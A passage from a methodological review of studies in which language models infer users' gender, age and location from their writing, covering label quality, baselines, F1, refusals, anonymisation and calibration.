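Small changes in wording can change the score. Staab and colleagues give the example of a writer who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing. If the writer mentions being six at the time, the age has a hardness of 2 because the reader only has to subtract. Mentioning first grade instead raises the hardness to 3 because the reader also has to know how old first graders are. The scores describe effort for a person, and a model that learned about the ice cream shop in training doesn't need to search for it.

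To check consistency, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the dataset twice. Where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and only seven of the 24 disagreements were serious. Most of the others were differences in precision, such as Boston versus Massachusetts. This is good agreement, but nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true.

### Only the inferable cases have labels

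With 520 profiles and eight attributes, PersonalReddit has 4,160 slots for a label. The labellers filled 1,184 of them, or 28%, and left the rest empty because they couldn't infer an answer. Staab and colleagues then dropped the labels with a certainty below 3, which left 1,066. Accuracy on this dataset is therefore measured only on the quarter of slots where a careful person could work out the answer and was fairly sure of it.

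| Attribute | Profiles with a label | With certainty of 3 or more | Share of all 520 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 311 | 279 | 54% |
| Location | 251 | 232 | 45% |
| Age | 149 | 120 | 23% |

Dropping uncertain labels is sensible because many may be wrong, but it removes mostly difficult cases. For gender, it removed 25 of the 78 labels with a hardness of 3 or more and 7 of the 233 easier ones.

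The choice of forums had already favoured profiles with clear evidence. The researchers kept only comments from 381 subreddits that were likely to reveal an attribute. They drafted the list with GPT-4 and filtered it by hand, and it includes city forums, AskWomen, breastfeeding and beards. The models didn't see these names, but comments in a forum about beards are often about the writer's own beard. Nguyen and colleagues had warned about this kind of sampling, citing studies that find Twitter users through accounts such as sororities, whose followers tend to have a strong gender identity. Results on such users may not hold for a random sample.

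The Amazon experiment shows how much accuracy can rise when only the reviews that readers felt sure about are counted. The three volunteers' majority answer was right for 83% of all the reviews that had one. It was "definitely" male or female for 53 of the 300 reviews, and it was right for 52 of those, or 98%.

GPT-4's accuracy on gender in PersonalReddit was also 98%, but this is not directly comparable with the 76% that the 70B model reached on self-reported labels in the Rutgers study. The Rutgers researchers scored the model on users whether or not their messages contained any hint of gender. If GPT-4 had also guessed for the 241 Reddit profiles without a usable gender label, and had done no better than a coin flip, it would have been right about roughly 273 + 120 = 393 of the 520 users, or 76%. The exact match is a coincidence, but scoring only the profiles with a usable gender label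 could by itself produce a gap of this size. PersonalReddit also keeps the kind of direct statements that the Rutgers researchers filtered out.

A missing label doesn't prove that the text contains no clue. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people in the United States which of eight attributes a language model could infer from short synthetic comments. The participants did only slightly better than chance. The PersonalReddit labellers were surely better at this, since the participants were ordinary people making quick judgments. Still, a model may find evidence in some profiles where the labellers found none, and without a label nobody can check whether its guess is right.

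### When a reader's label is the right target

A reader's label is the correct ground truth when the question is how other people see a writer. Sikdar and colleagues wanted to know whether Amazon customers rate a review as less helpful when they think a woman wrote it. If a woman posts under the name Andrew, other customers will respond to her as a man, so her own account of her gender is the wrong label here. *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for testing gender bias in models that process images, uses the term "perceived gender presentation" for labels that outside annotators assign from a photograph. The term makes clear that the label may differ from the person's identity.

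The difference matters most for groups that readers rarely recognise, such as non-binary people. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) describes a procedure that labels academics' gender from their names and, where a name is unclear, from photographs. When tested on 811 academics who had reported their own gender, the procedure misclassified none of the women, two of the men and all 15 of the non-binary academics. People who looked at photographs labelled three of the 15 as non-binary, but the name-based step came first and had already classed those three as men or women. The PersonalReddit guidelines told labellers to leave gender blank for anyone who seemed neither male nor female, so a gender score on that dataset excludes such users.

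Testing a privacy claim requires comparing a model's guesses with the truth about the writer. For example, a company that says an advertiser could learn users' ages from its chat logs has to show that guesses match users' real ages. Labels assigned by readers can support only a narrower claim, that a model reaches the same conclusions as a careful human investigator at a fraction of the cost. PersonalReddit is good evidence for that claim, at least for profiles where the investigator could reach a conclusion.

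## Giving the models text and reading their answers

A model's accuracy depends on the text it reads and on how researchers count its replies. Changing either one can shift accuracy by more than the 13 to 15 points separating the smallest and largest models in the four-model table, so a fair comparison has to keep both the same.

### How much text the model reads

Zaman and Garimella had Llama-3.3-70B guess each attribute at twenty steps, from the oldest 5% of a user's filtered history to the whole of it. Accuracy across all 1,057 users changed as follows:

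| Share of history | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

More text helped most with country and hardly at all with gender.

Zaman and Garimella also recorded how much of a user's history the model had read when its guesses became right and stayed right. The median was 5%, the smallest amount they tested, for country and gender, and 70% for age. These medians cover only users whose final guess was right, which for age is about half. For country, the model was right from the first 5% onwards for between 41% and 59% of all users. For gender, the median was 5% for men but 20% for women, partly because a model that tends to guess "male" is right about most men from the start.

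The 70% median for age is also doubtful because accuracy fell from 52% at the 60% step to 43% at the 65% step, then returned to 53% at the next. That looks more like a fault in one run than an effect of the text. A user whose guess was wrong at 65% can't count as stably right before 70%, so the drop may have raised the median. When Zaman and Garimella analysed 212 of the Indian donors separately, the mean share of the history needed for age was 15.7%, compared with 53.8% for the whole cohort, although accuracy was similar.

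More text can also lower accuracy. Accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it, while it rose for the other three countries. Perhaps some Brazilians wrote more in English later, which would make their Portuguese stand out less.

The amount of text in a given percentage of a history varies by donor. Donors wrote about a thousand messages each on average, so 5% is often several dozen messages, but for someone who wrote 20 it is one. New tests should therefore also record the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that models process). Models also differ in how much text they can read at once. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 accept about 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3 32B accepts about 32,000 unless the user changes a setting, so "the whole history" may mean less text for one model than for another. Staab and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only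 Reddit profiles short enough for every model they tested, at most about 3,000 tokens.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. The 212 Indian donors also shared their Google and YouTube histories, and the same 70B model guessed their age and gender from each source. Its weighted F1 for age was 0.54 from ChatGPT messages, 0.49 from YouTube searches, 0.44 from Google searches and 0.39 from videos watched. For gender, Google searches gave the highest score, 0.90, but all four sources were within 0.04 of each other.

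### One conversation at a time

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested a model on much less text per person. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 English conversations between 1,500 paid participants and various chatbots, with self-reported labels. Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, read one conversation at a time and chose an option for each of seven attributes. Where every case has one label and gets one guess, the micro-averaged F1 that the researchers report is the same as accuracy:

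| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the most common answer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (three brackets) | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender (three options) | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi did better than always giving the most common answer for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. The researchers didn't ask it to guess country, the attribute that models guess best in the Rutgers study.

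The contrast with the Rutgers results is smaller than it first appears, because the most common answer is right more often in some samples than in others. Measured as points above that answer, the scores line up fairly well:

| Text per guess | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, one conversation | +9 | −2 |
| Rutgers, first 5% of the history | +7 | +3 |
| Rutgers, whole history | +10 | +12 |

In both studies the model could infer something about gender from a little text, but almost nothing about age. This fits the idea that clues to age are sparse, so a model needs a long history to find enough of them. But the two studies differ in more than the amount of text. About 60% of the PRISM conversations followed an instruction to discuss a controversial subject or the participant's values, and people arguing about abortion may reveal less about their daily lives than people asking for help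 with homework. Neplenbroek and colleagues also turned off Kimi's reasoning mode to save money. Comparing different lengths of text within the Rutgers study gives better evidence about the effect of length, because the users and the model stay the same.

### Removing clues before the model guesses

The Rutgers filter removed messages in which users described themselves, but it is unclear whether place names stayed in. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that a separate program removed named entities such as places and organisations, but in their methods section they write that they used its output only to audit what users disclose. If the place names stayed in, guessing the country was easier than the description of the logs as "sanitized" suggests.

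Using Llama-3.3-70B as both filter and guesser is a reasonable way to test one model, but it complicates comparison with smaller ones. Self-descriptions that the 70B model fails to recognise stay in the text, and it will probably miss them again when it guesses. A model from another developer might catch them, which would put the 70B model at a slight disadvantage. On the other hand, removing statements such as "I am 25" may widen the gap between sizes, because a small model can use them about as well as a large one.

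It is fairer to filter the text once, preferably with a model from outside the comparison, and give every model the same text. If each model filtered its own text, a weak model would filter poorly and leave itself an easier test. Zaman and Garimella don't say whether they used filtered text for the predictions in the four-model table. They probably did, because the 70B model's accuracies there are within about two points of its accuracies on the whole filtered cohort.

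#### Commercial anonymisation

In 2023, Staab and colleagues ran the PersonalReddit comments through a commercial anonymisation tool from Microsoft and replaced everything it flagged with asterisks, including place names and words it was unsure about. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the five attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 points where the writer had stated the fact outright, but by only 8 points on the few hardest cases.

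A newer test gives a different picture. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the guesser. They compared Microsoft's masking with four methods that use language models to rewrite the text:

| Accuracy | Original text | After Microsoft's masking | Lowest of the four rewriting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 59.3% | 10.2% | 4.5% |
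| Gender | 89.0% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Age | 50.0% | 37.9% | 32.9% |

Accuracy on location fell far more than in 2023, but this doesn't establish that masking has improved. Shen and colleagues call their data PersonalReddit, but Staab and colleagues never published the real profiles, so these texts are probably the synthetic examples they released instead. An invented comment may reveal location through a single place name, where a real person would leave several clues. Shen and colleagues also dropped texts whose purpose was unclear. The scores are somewhat noisy even after averaging over five runs, since accuracy on income rose by two points after masking, which can't have added information. The result for gender is more informative, because accuracy stayed above 70% with every method. Gender shows in so many small choices of subject and wording that deleting a short list of words can't hide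 it.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could still be identified from anonymised text. They generated texts from American census records with invented names and addresses, ran 12 anonymisation tools on them and had a language model try to recover the details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or a combination of traits that fewer than five Americans were likely to share. The average risk of re-identification was 44% when the texts gave the details in a standard form and 69% when the form was unusual. Most tools failed to reduce the risk from details that the text only implied.

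Low accuracy after editing doesn't prove that the information is gone. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) swapped the words that revealed a patient's sex in medical case descriptions for their opposites, such as "he" for "she". This misled GPT-4o-mini in 74% of cases, so the edit looked like excellent protection when judged by accuracy. But when they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. With only two possible answers, accuracy far below 50% is a warning sign, because anyone who notices the pattern can reverse the guesses.

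### Fixed options, free answers and extra guesses

A fixed list of options makes answers easy to score and rules out some mistakes. In the Rutgers study, the model could name any country, and it was right for 857 of the 1,057 users. Of the 200 errors, 124 named a country other than the four in the study, and ten were invalid or ambiguous. If Zaman and Garimella had offered only those four, the model would have had to choose among them in those 124 cases, and accuracy could have reached 93% instead of 81%. A real adversary usually has no such list, so letting the model answer freely is a more realistic test.

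Accuracy and weighted F1 can also differ when models answer freely, so the two aren't interchangeable when comparing published figures. If a model guesses "United States" for a Nigerian, recall for Nigeria falls, but precision doesn't fall for any of the four countries in the study, because the United States isn't one of them. With 5% of the history, accuracy on country was 59% and weighted F1 was 70%.

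Someone also has to decide when a free answer is close enough. Staab and colleagues matched the text automatically, had GPT-4 compare the answers that didn't match and settled the remaining cases by hand. They put answers such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland in a separate category, "less precise", which is better than calling them right or wrong. For age, they accepted any guess within five years. Under the Rutgers brackets, which split at 35, a guess of 33 for someone aged 36 is wrong even though it is only three years off, and a guess of 26 for someone aged 34 is right even though it is eight years off.

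The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. Duong and colleagues found that when models were asked about a person's sex with no text to read, they often chose an option based on its position. To correct for this, the researchers asked the question with the options in each order and weighted the two results equally. Without this correction, a small model that strongly tends to pick the first option could look better or worse than it is, depending on which option came first.

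Some tests let the model decline to answer. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes an instruction to answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. A cautious model will answer fewer questions than in a forced choice and get a larger share of them right, so the result needs two numbers, the share of cases answered and the accuracy on those.

#### One guess or three

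On PersonalReddit, GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of labels, and one of its first three was right for 95.2%. In many of the cases where only the second or third guess was right, the first was probably a near miss, such as a neighbouring category of education. The top-3 score is useful when an adversary can check several candidates, for example by comparing three possible cities with a public register.

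A top-3 score means little when there are few options. If gender has only two possible answers, three guesses always include the right one, and three different random picks from four age brackets succeed 75% of the time. With *K* equally likely options and *m* different guesses, chance alone gives *m*/*K*. A top-3 score averaged over eight attributes mixes these easy cases with harder ones, such as naming a city. Comparing one model's top-3 score with the accuracy of another's first guess would also give the first model about ten extra points, even if the two were equally able.

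#### Reasoning before the answer

In the Rutgers study, the model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer. Zaman and Garimella write that this raised accuracy, but the appendix they cite gives no scores without the reasoning. Staab and colleagues also asked for reasoning, while Neplenbroek and colleagues turned it off. These studies don't show how many points the reasoning adds, or whether it helps large models more than small ones. A comparison of sizes should use the same reasoning setting for every model and leave enough room for the answer, because a model that reaches its length limit while still reasoning gives no answer.

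### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some models refuse to guess personal facts. In 2023, Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7% of requests and Anthropic's models 2.8%, while Meta's Llama 2 refused none. Staab and colleagues noticed that many of the PaLM 2 refusals were for comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a general safety filter may have caused them. Kimi gave no answer for 530 of the 8,011 PRISM conversations, and most of those 530 were on controversial topics.

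The way refusals count can change which model comes first. Suppose that model A guesses the gender of 100 people and is right about 76, while model B refuses 20 of them and is right about 64 of the other 80:

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 76% | 64% |
| Left out | 76% | 80% |
| Replaced by a coin flip | 76% | 74% |

Counting refusals as errors is right for measuring what someone would learn by using the model as it is. Leaving them out gives a closer measure of what the model can infer, but only if both models are scored on the same 80 people, since the refused cases may be unusually easy or hard. Duong and colleagues tested a reasoning model that declined some questions. Whether one anonymisation method was reliably better than another depended on whether they dropped the declined answers or replaced them with the guess the model made without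 any text. They recommend stating the rule and reporting both results.

The PRISM scores probably cover only the conversations that Kimi answered. If so, counting its refusals as errors would lower its gender score from 58.6 to about 54.7.

A model may make a good guess but still give an answer that the scoring program can't read, because it put the guess in the wrong place, added a second label or broke the expected format. This affects small models more. In 2023, every model except GPT-4 often had trouble with the required format, so Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 reformat the faulty answers, then read by hand any that a program still couldn't process. Neplenbroek and colleagues left smaller models out of the guessing test, partly because those models struggle to produce JSON, a structured format for data.

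Zaman and Garimella count invalid answers as errors. Under this scoring, a small model that would be right about gender 70% of the time gets 63% if one in ten of its answers is unreadable for reasons unrelated to the user. The lower score matters to someone who wants to run the model on thousands of people without supervision, but the seven lost points don't reflect a weaker ability to infer gender from text. The scoring hardly affects the 70B model, which gave only ten invalid or ambiguous answers about country. Zaman and Garimella give no such count for the three smaller models, so some of the gap in the four-model table could come from formatting.

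A few precautions reduce the problem. Asking for one attribute at a time, as the Rutgers researchers did, is easier for a small model than asking for seven in one structured reply. A second model can repair broken answers, but it should be given only the answer, because it may add its own guess if it also has the user's text. Duong and colleagues avoided formatting by reading the probability that the model gave to each option. This works only when researchers have access to those probabilities, as with open models. With any method, researchers should report wrong, refused and unreadable answers separately for each model.

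### Checking the answers by hand

One Rutgers author checked the answers for the four-model table by hand. The work was mostly mechanical, since "Male" either matches the survey or doesn't, and a program could have done it for all 1,057 users. A person is useful for unclear cases, such as an answer that names two countries or a label that contradicts the reasoning before it.

A checker's expectations can also influence the score in those cases. Zaman and Garimella don't mention hiding which model wrote each output. If the checker expected the largest model to win and gave it the benefit of the doubt on two of 100 answers, that would explain two points of its five- or six-point lead over the runner-up. In a blind check, someone removes the model names and shuffles the outputs first, so that any leniency applies equally to all models. Shen and colleagues did this when ten people rated their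 anonymised texts.

In double checking, two people score the same outputs independently and then compare their scores. This catches slips and shows how many answers were open to interpretation. Elsewhere in the study, Zaman and Garimella had a second reader check 60 of the 600 explanations that one researcher had sorted by stereotype, and the two agreed on 91.7%. Agreement on demographic labels would probably be higher, because they need less interpretation. Even so, a second reader could have scored the 1,200 outputs behind the four-model table in perhaps a day or two, and only the disputed answers would have needed discussion.

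## Scoring guesses against baselines, by group and by confidence

Accuracy means little without a baseline. In the Rutgers cohort, a program that ignored the text and always gave the most common answer ("India", "male" and "25–34") would be right for 456, 697 and 424 of the 1,057 users, or 43%, 66% and 40%. Subtracting these majority baselines from the accuracies of the four models gives a much less flattering picture:

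| Points above the baseline | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | +25 | −4 | −2 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | +29 | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +34 | +5 | +6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +40 | +10 | +11 |

On gender and age, the 8B model did worse than a baseline that ignores the messages and always guesses the most common answer in the cohort. The 12B model roughly matched that baseline. Only country guesses were well above the baseline at every model size. However, the baselines come from the full cohort, while the accuracies come from a sample of 100 cases. A random sample of that size might easily contain 61 or 71 men, which would move the gender baseline by five points.

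A model can score below the baseline and still have learned something from the text. If the 8B model correctly identified 60% of the women and 63% of the men, its accuracy would be 62%, as in the table. It would answer "female" for 60% of women but only 37% of men, which would help anyone looking for women. Without separate scores for men and women, readers can't tell whether the 8B model did this or guessed at random.

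For country, the majority baseline is too easy to beat, because many Brazilians write in Portuguese. If every Brazilian user's history were recognisable by its language, guessing "Brazil" for Portuguese and "India" for everything else would be right for 661 users, or 63%. The 8B model's 68% is only five points higher.

### Weighted and macro F1

Macro F1, unlike weighted F1, is the plain average of the groups' F1 scores, so 59 people aged 45 or over count as much as 424 people aged 25 to 34. Zaman and Garimella give both for the 70B model on the whole cohort. The scores for always giving the most common answer follow from the group sizes:

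| | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, 70B model | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Country, always "India" | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Gender, 70B model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gender, always "male" | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Age, 70B model | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Age, always "25–34" | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The constant answer does much worse on F1 than on accuracy because its F1 is zero for every group but one. Always answering "male" gives men a precision of 0.66, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.79. The F1 for women is zero, so weighted F1 is 0.66 × 0.79, or 0.52. The model's lead over the baseline is therefore larger in F1. On age, the same guesses lead by 28 points in weighted F1 and 12 in accuracy. Both leads are correct, but comparing a weighted F1 with an accuracy baseline, or the other way round, gives a meaningless number.

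Macro F1 is more sensitive than weighted F1 to failures on small groups. The model's F1 for users aged 45 or over is zero. Raising it to 0.5 would add 12.5 points to macro F1 but fewer than three to weighted F1. Macro F1 and accuracy can also rank results differently. When the model had read 55% of each history, its macro F1 on age was 0.40, the highest at any step, and its accuracy was 48%. With the whole history, macro F1 fell to 0.38 but accuracy was higher, at 52%.

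Weighted F1 also changes with the make-up of the sample. Among the 212 Indian donors who also shared their search histories, the 70B model scored 0.88 on gender from ChatGPT messages, compared with 0.76 for the whole cohort. It was hardly better at recognising women than in the whole cohort (53% against 50%). Of the 212 donors, 174 were men, so always answering "male" would give a weighted F1 of 0.74 and an accuracy of 82%. The model's accuracy was about 89%, which is seven points higher but a smaller gain than on the whole cohort.

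A trained classifier is a harder baseline to beat. Zaman and Garimella used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and gave it word frequencies, measures of style, topics and sentiment. They trained it on four fifths of the users and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every user was tested once. Its weighted F1 was 0.52 for country, 0.64 for gender and 0.48 for age. The language model beat it easily on country and gender but by only three points on age, so their abstract's claim that the model is "well above" both baselines is too strong for age. The 0.52 for country also looks low for a classifier whose inputs included the frequencies of Portuguese words, since the simple language rule described above would score about 0.50.

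### Which groups the model recognises

The overall scores combine very different results for different groups. These are the 70B model's scores on complete histories:

| Group | Users | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Men | 697 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Women | 360 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
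| 18–24 | 389 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25–34 | 424 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 35–44 | 185 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model did better than a coin flip, even though its recall for women was only 0.50. It misclassified just 56 of the 697 men as women, whereas a coin flip would have misclassified about half of them. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. That is 46%, slightly less than the half that Zaman and Garimella report, because another 14 women evidently got an invalid or ambiguous answer. Overall, the model answered "male" in 77% of its usable replies, although only 66% of the users were men.

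For country, the main weakness is Pakistan. The model missed 89 Pakistanis and 51 Nigerians. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that it mistook these users for Americans or Britons, but that can't be true of all 140, since only 113 guesses in the whole cohort named either country. Judging by its precision for India, the model answered "India" about 493 times and was right 434 times, so it placed roughly 59 people from the other three countries there. Many of them were probably Pakistanis, whose English, exams and currency name resemble those of Indians, so this mistake has little to do with a tendency to guess Western countries by default.

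Recall for age falls steadily from the youngest bracket to the oldest. It was zero for users aged 45 or over. That group had only 59 people, but recall was also zero for the 18 oldest members of the Indian sub-cohort, whether the model used ChatGPT messages, Google searches, YouTube searches or videos watched.

### Stereotypes in the model's explanations

Zaman and Garimella looked for recurring assumptions in the 70B model's explanations. They drew 200 explanations for each attribute, sampling so that small groups were represented. From the first 50 of each they developed a list of themes, which they then applied to the other 150. They report four patterns:

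- Technical content suggests a man. The triggers include coding, Linux, cybersecurity and finance.
- Technical skill suggests someone in the West. Explanations for Nigerian and Pakistani developers cited their proficiency as a reason to answer "United States" or "United Kingdom".
- Fluent English suggests an American, unless the text contains local slang, a currency or another regional marker.
- Contemporary interests suggest a young person. The model placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets.

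The model made similar errors when guessing from search histories. It guessed that women who searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certifications were men, and that men who searched for romantic Bollywood songs or crafts were women. *DAIQ* (2025) audited other models' guesses based on users' questions and found that the models linked nurses, caregivers and teachers to women, and accountants, investors and software professionals to men.

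Zaman and Garimella also searched all of the model's more than 63,000 explanations for words typical of each pattern, such as "Linux" or "digital native". They list the words but give no counts. Counts would show only how often the model mentions these things, not how often its guesses are right. The model may mention Linux when it correctly guesses that a man is male, but also when it wrongly guesses that a woman is male.

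The error rates fit the four patterns, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. The prompt may have influenced the guesses, for example. The single worked example in the gender prompt ended in "Male", and the one in the age prompt ended in "18–24". The model gave both answers too often, choosing "18–24" about 450 times when 389 users belonged there. It wasn't simply copying the examples, because the country example ended in "Germany", which the model named only once. Still, rerunning the test with "Female" in the gender example would be easy and would show how much of the skew toward "Male" comes from the prompt.

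Changing the text is a better way to find causes than reading explanations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) compared neutral conversations with ones containing content stereotypical of some group. The researchers read the model's assumptions with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. For one Llama model, the probe never predicted that the user was Asian in neutral conversations, but it did so in 24.6% of cases by the end of conversations with stereotypical content. When asked directly about the user, the models mentioned the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Stereotypes can affect a model's internal state without appearing in what it writes.

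Articulate self-criticism is also poor evidence of accuracy. In the experiment with three handwritten exam answers, Lee told the models the true ages after they had guessed and asked why they had guessed as they did. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. But it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it saw the answers without any context.

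### Age in brackets and in years

Scoring by age bracket counts every wrong guess equally, even though for a 44-year-old donor, "45 or over" may be off by only a year and "18–24" is off by at least 20. Zaman and Garimella had the donors' exact ages but chose to ask for brackets, so their results can't show how far off the guesses were. They rightly avoid converting each bracket to its midpoint afterwards, which would only create false precision.

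The usual alternative is the mean absolute error, the average distance in years between the guess and the true age. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) used it to measure how well models guessed the birth years of 100,000 Florida voters from their names alone. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was off by 15.0 years on average. Guessing 1970 for everyone would have given an average error of 16.2 years. A name is much weaker evidence than months of messages, so these figures don't indicate how well a model can guess age from writing.

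An error in years also needs a baseline, because its size depends on how much ages vary in the group. The best constant guess is the median age, which gives the smallest possible mean absolute error. Florida voters range from teenagers to people over 90, so even a sensible guess will often miss by a decade. The readers of tweets in the experiment by Flekova and colleagues were off by half as much as Claude was on the voters, but the people they judged also varied less in age. Relative to their own baselines, the readers reduced the error by 15% and Claude by 7%.

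Claude's age guesses were 10.7 years too young on average, and GPT-3.5's were 16.4. An adversary who knows about a consistent bias can correct for it, so the average signed error should be reported alongside the absolute error. Models also tend to guess round numbers. When AlNuaimi and colleagues asked for the ages of finance professionals in Hong Kong, Qwen-2-7B answered 35 for more than 60% of them. If one age bracket ends at 34 and the next starts at 35, this tendency can put many people aged 33 or 34 in the wrong bracket.

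A third method, used by Staab and colleagues, counts a guess as correct if it is close enough. GPT-4's 78.3% accuracy on age in PersonalReddit therefore isn't comparable with the 51% or 52% that the Rutgers model reached on age brackets.

In one version of the exam test, Lee gave the models no list of ages to choose from and counted a guess as correct if it was within three years. Claude Fable 5 had nearly always matched the 17-year-old's answer to the right label, but only 26% of its open guesses were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 33%, and three of the six models were never within three years. Choosing among three listed writers is evidently far easier than estimating an age. Lee also accepted any range that included 17, so even a guess as vague as "15 to 45" would be correct. A fair rule should limit the width of the range.

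### Whether the model knows when it is right

Someone who uses a model's guesses will also want to know which ones to trust. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Lee asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every match. When the models saw the three exam answers without context, they did as follows:

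| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.60 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did no better, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. Claude was underconfident.

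The simplest summary is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, but it can be close to zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help separate right guesses from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is one point, yet across the versions of the test that used matching, its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Expected calibration error is a common and more detailed measure. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) defines it by sorting guesses into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of guesses. But as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model can bring this error close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy. If the 70B Rutgers model attached "76%" to every guess about gender, it would look perfectly calibrated, but its confidence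 wouldn't help anyone tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

The Brier score closes the loophole. For each guess *i*, let *cᵢ* be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared difference, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A wrong guess made with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and one made with 60% costs 0.36. To see why honesty pays, suppose that a guess has a true probability *q* of being right. The expected cost of stating *c* is

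*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *c* = *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the score worse. The second term is smallest when *q* is close to 0 or 1, which rewards a model that can separate its safe guesses from its doubtful ones. The approximate scores in the table assume that each model stated its mean confidence every time, which is nearly true because stated confidence varied little. A person who matched the answers at random and stated a confidence of 33% would score 0.22, much better than DeepSeek's 0.60 for about the same number of correct answers.

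Another version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model gives to all the options. It runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version each one uses. Its natural baseline is to predict the same probabilities for everyone, equal to each option's share of the sample. In the Rutgers cohort, that baseline would score 0.45 for gender, 0.67 for age and 0.71 for country.

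In one version of the exam test, Lee asked the models to give each of the three writers a probability. DeepSeek gave the true writer 25% on average, so its score must have been at least 0.84, worse than the 0.67 for giving each writer one third. Claude's top choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the true writer only 59% on average.

Adversaries can correct some miscalibration by testing the model on a few hundred people of known age and replacing each stated confidence level with the share of guesses that were right at that level. This fails when confidence is unrelated to correctness. Stated confidence was slightly higher for Claude's correct matches than for its incorrect ones, but lower for the correct matches of Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o. However, every model judged the same three texts repeatedly, so one text that a model consistently got wrong could produce such a pattern. The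 confidence figures are good evidence that models can guess age wrongly with high confidence, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

Context also changed accuracy. When Lee said the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. A reminder that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%.

Larger tests also find that models differ widely. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports how often newer models named the wrong author of a public text with at least 80% confidence. The rate was 0.3% of all answers for Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's mean confidence was 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time. The same measure would work for guesses of age or gender, although naming an individual is a different task. *Assessing and Mitigating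 Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were poorly calibrated when rating texts on 14 social-science concepts. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the models' words was somewhat better calibrated than the confidence they stated.

In the Rutgers study, the model was prompted for an explanation and a label but not for a confidence level, so the results show which users it labeled incorrectly but not its confidence in each guess.

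### Exposure and misattribution

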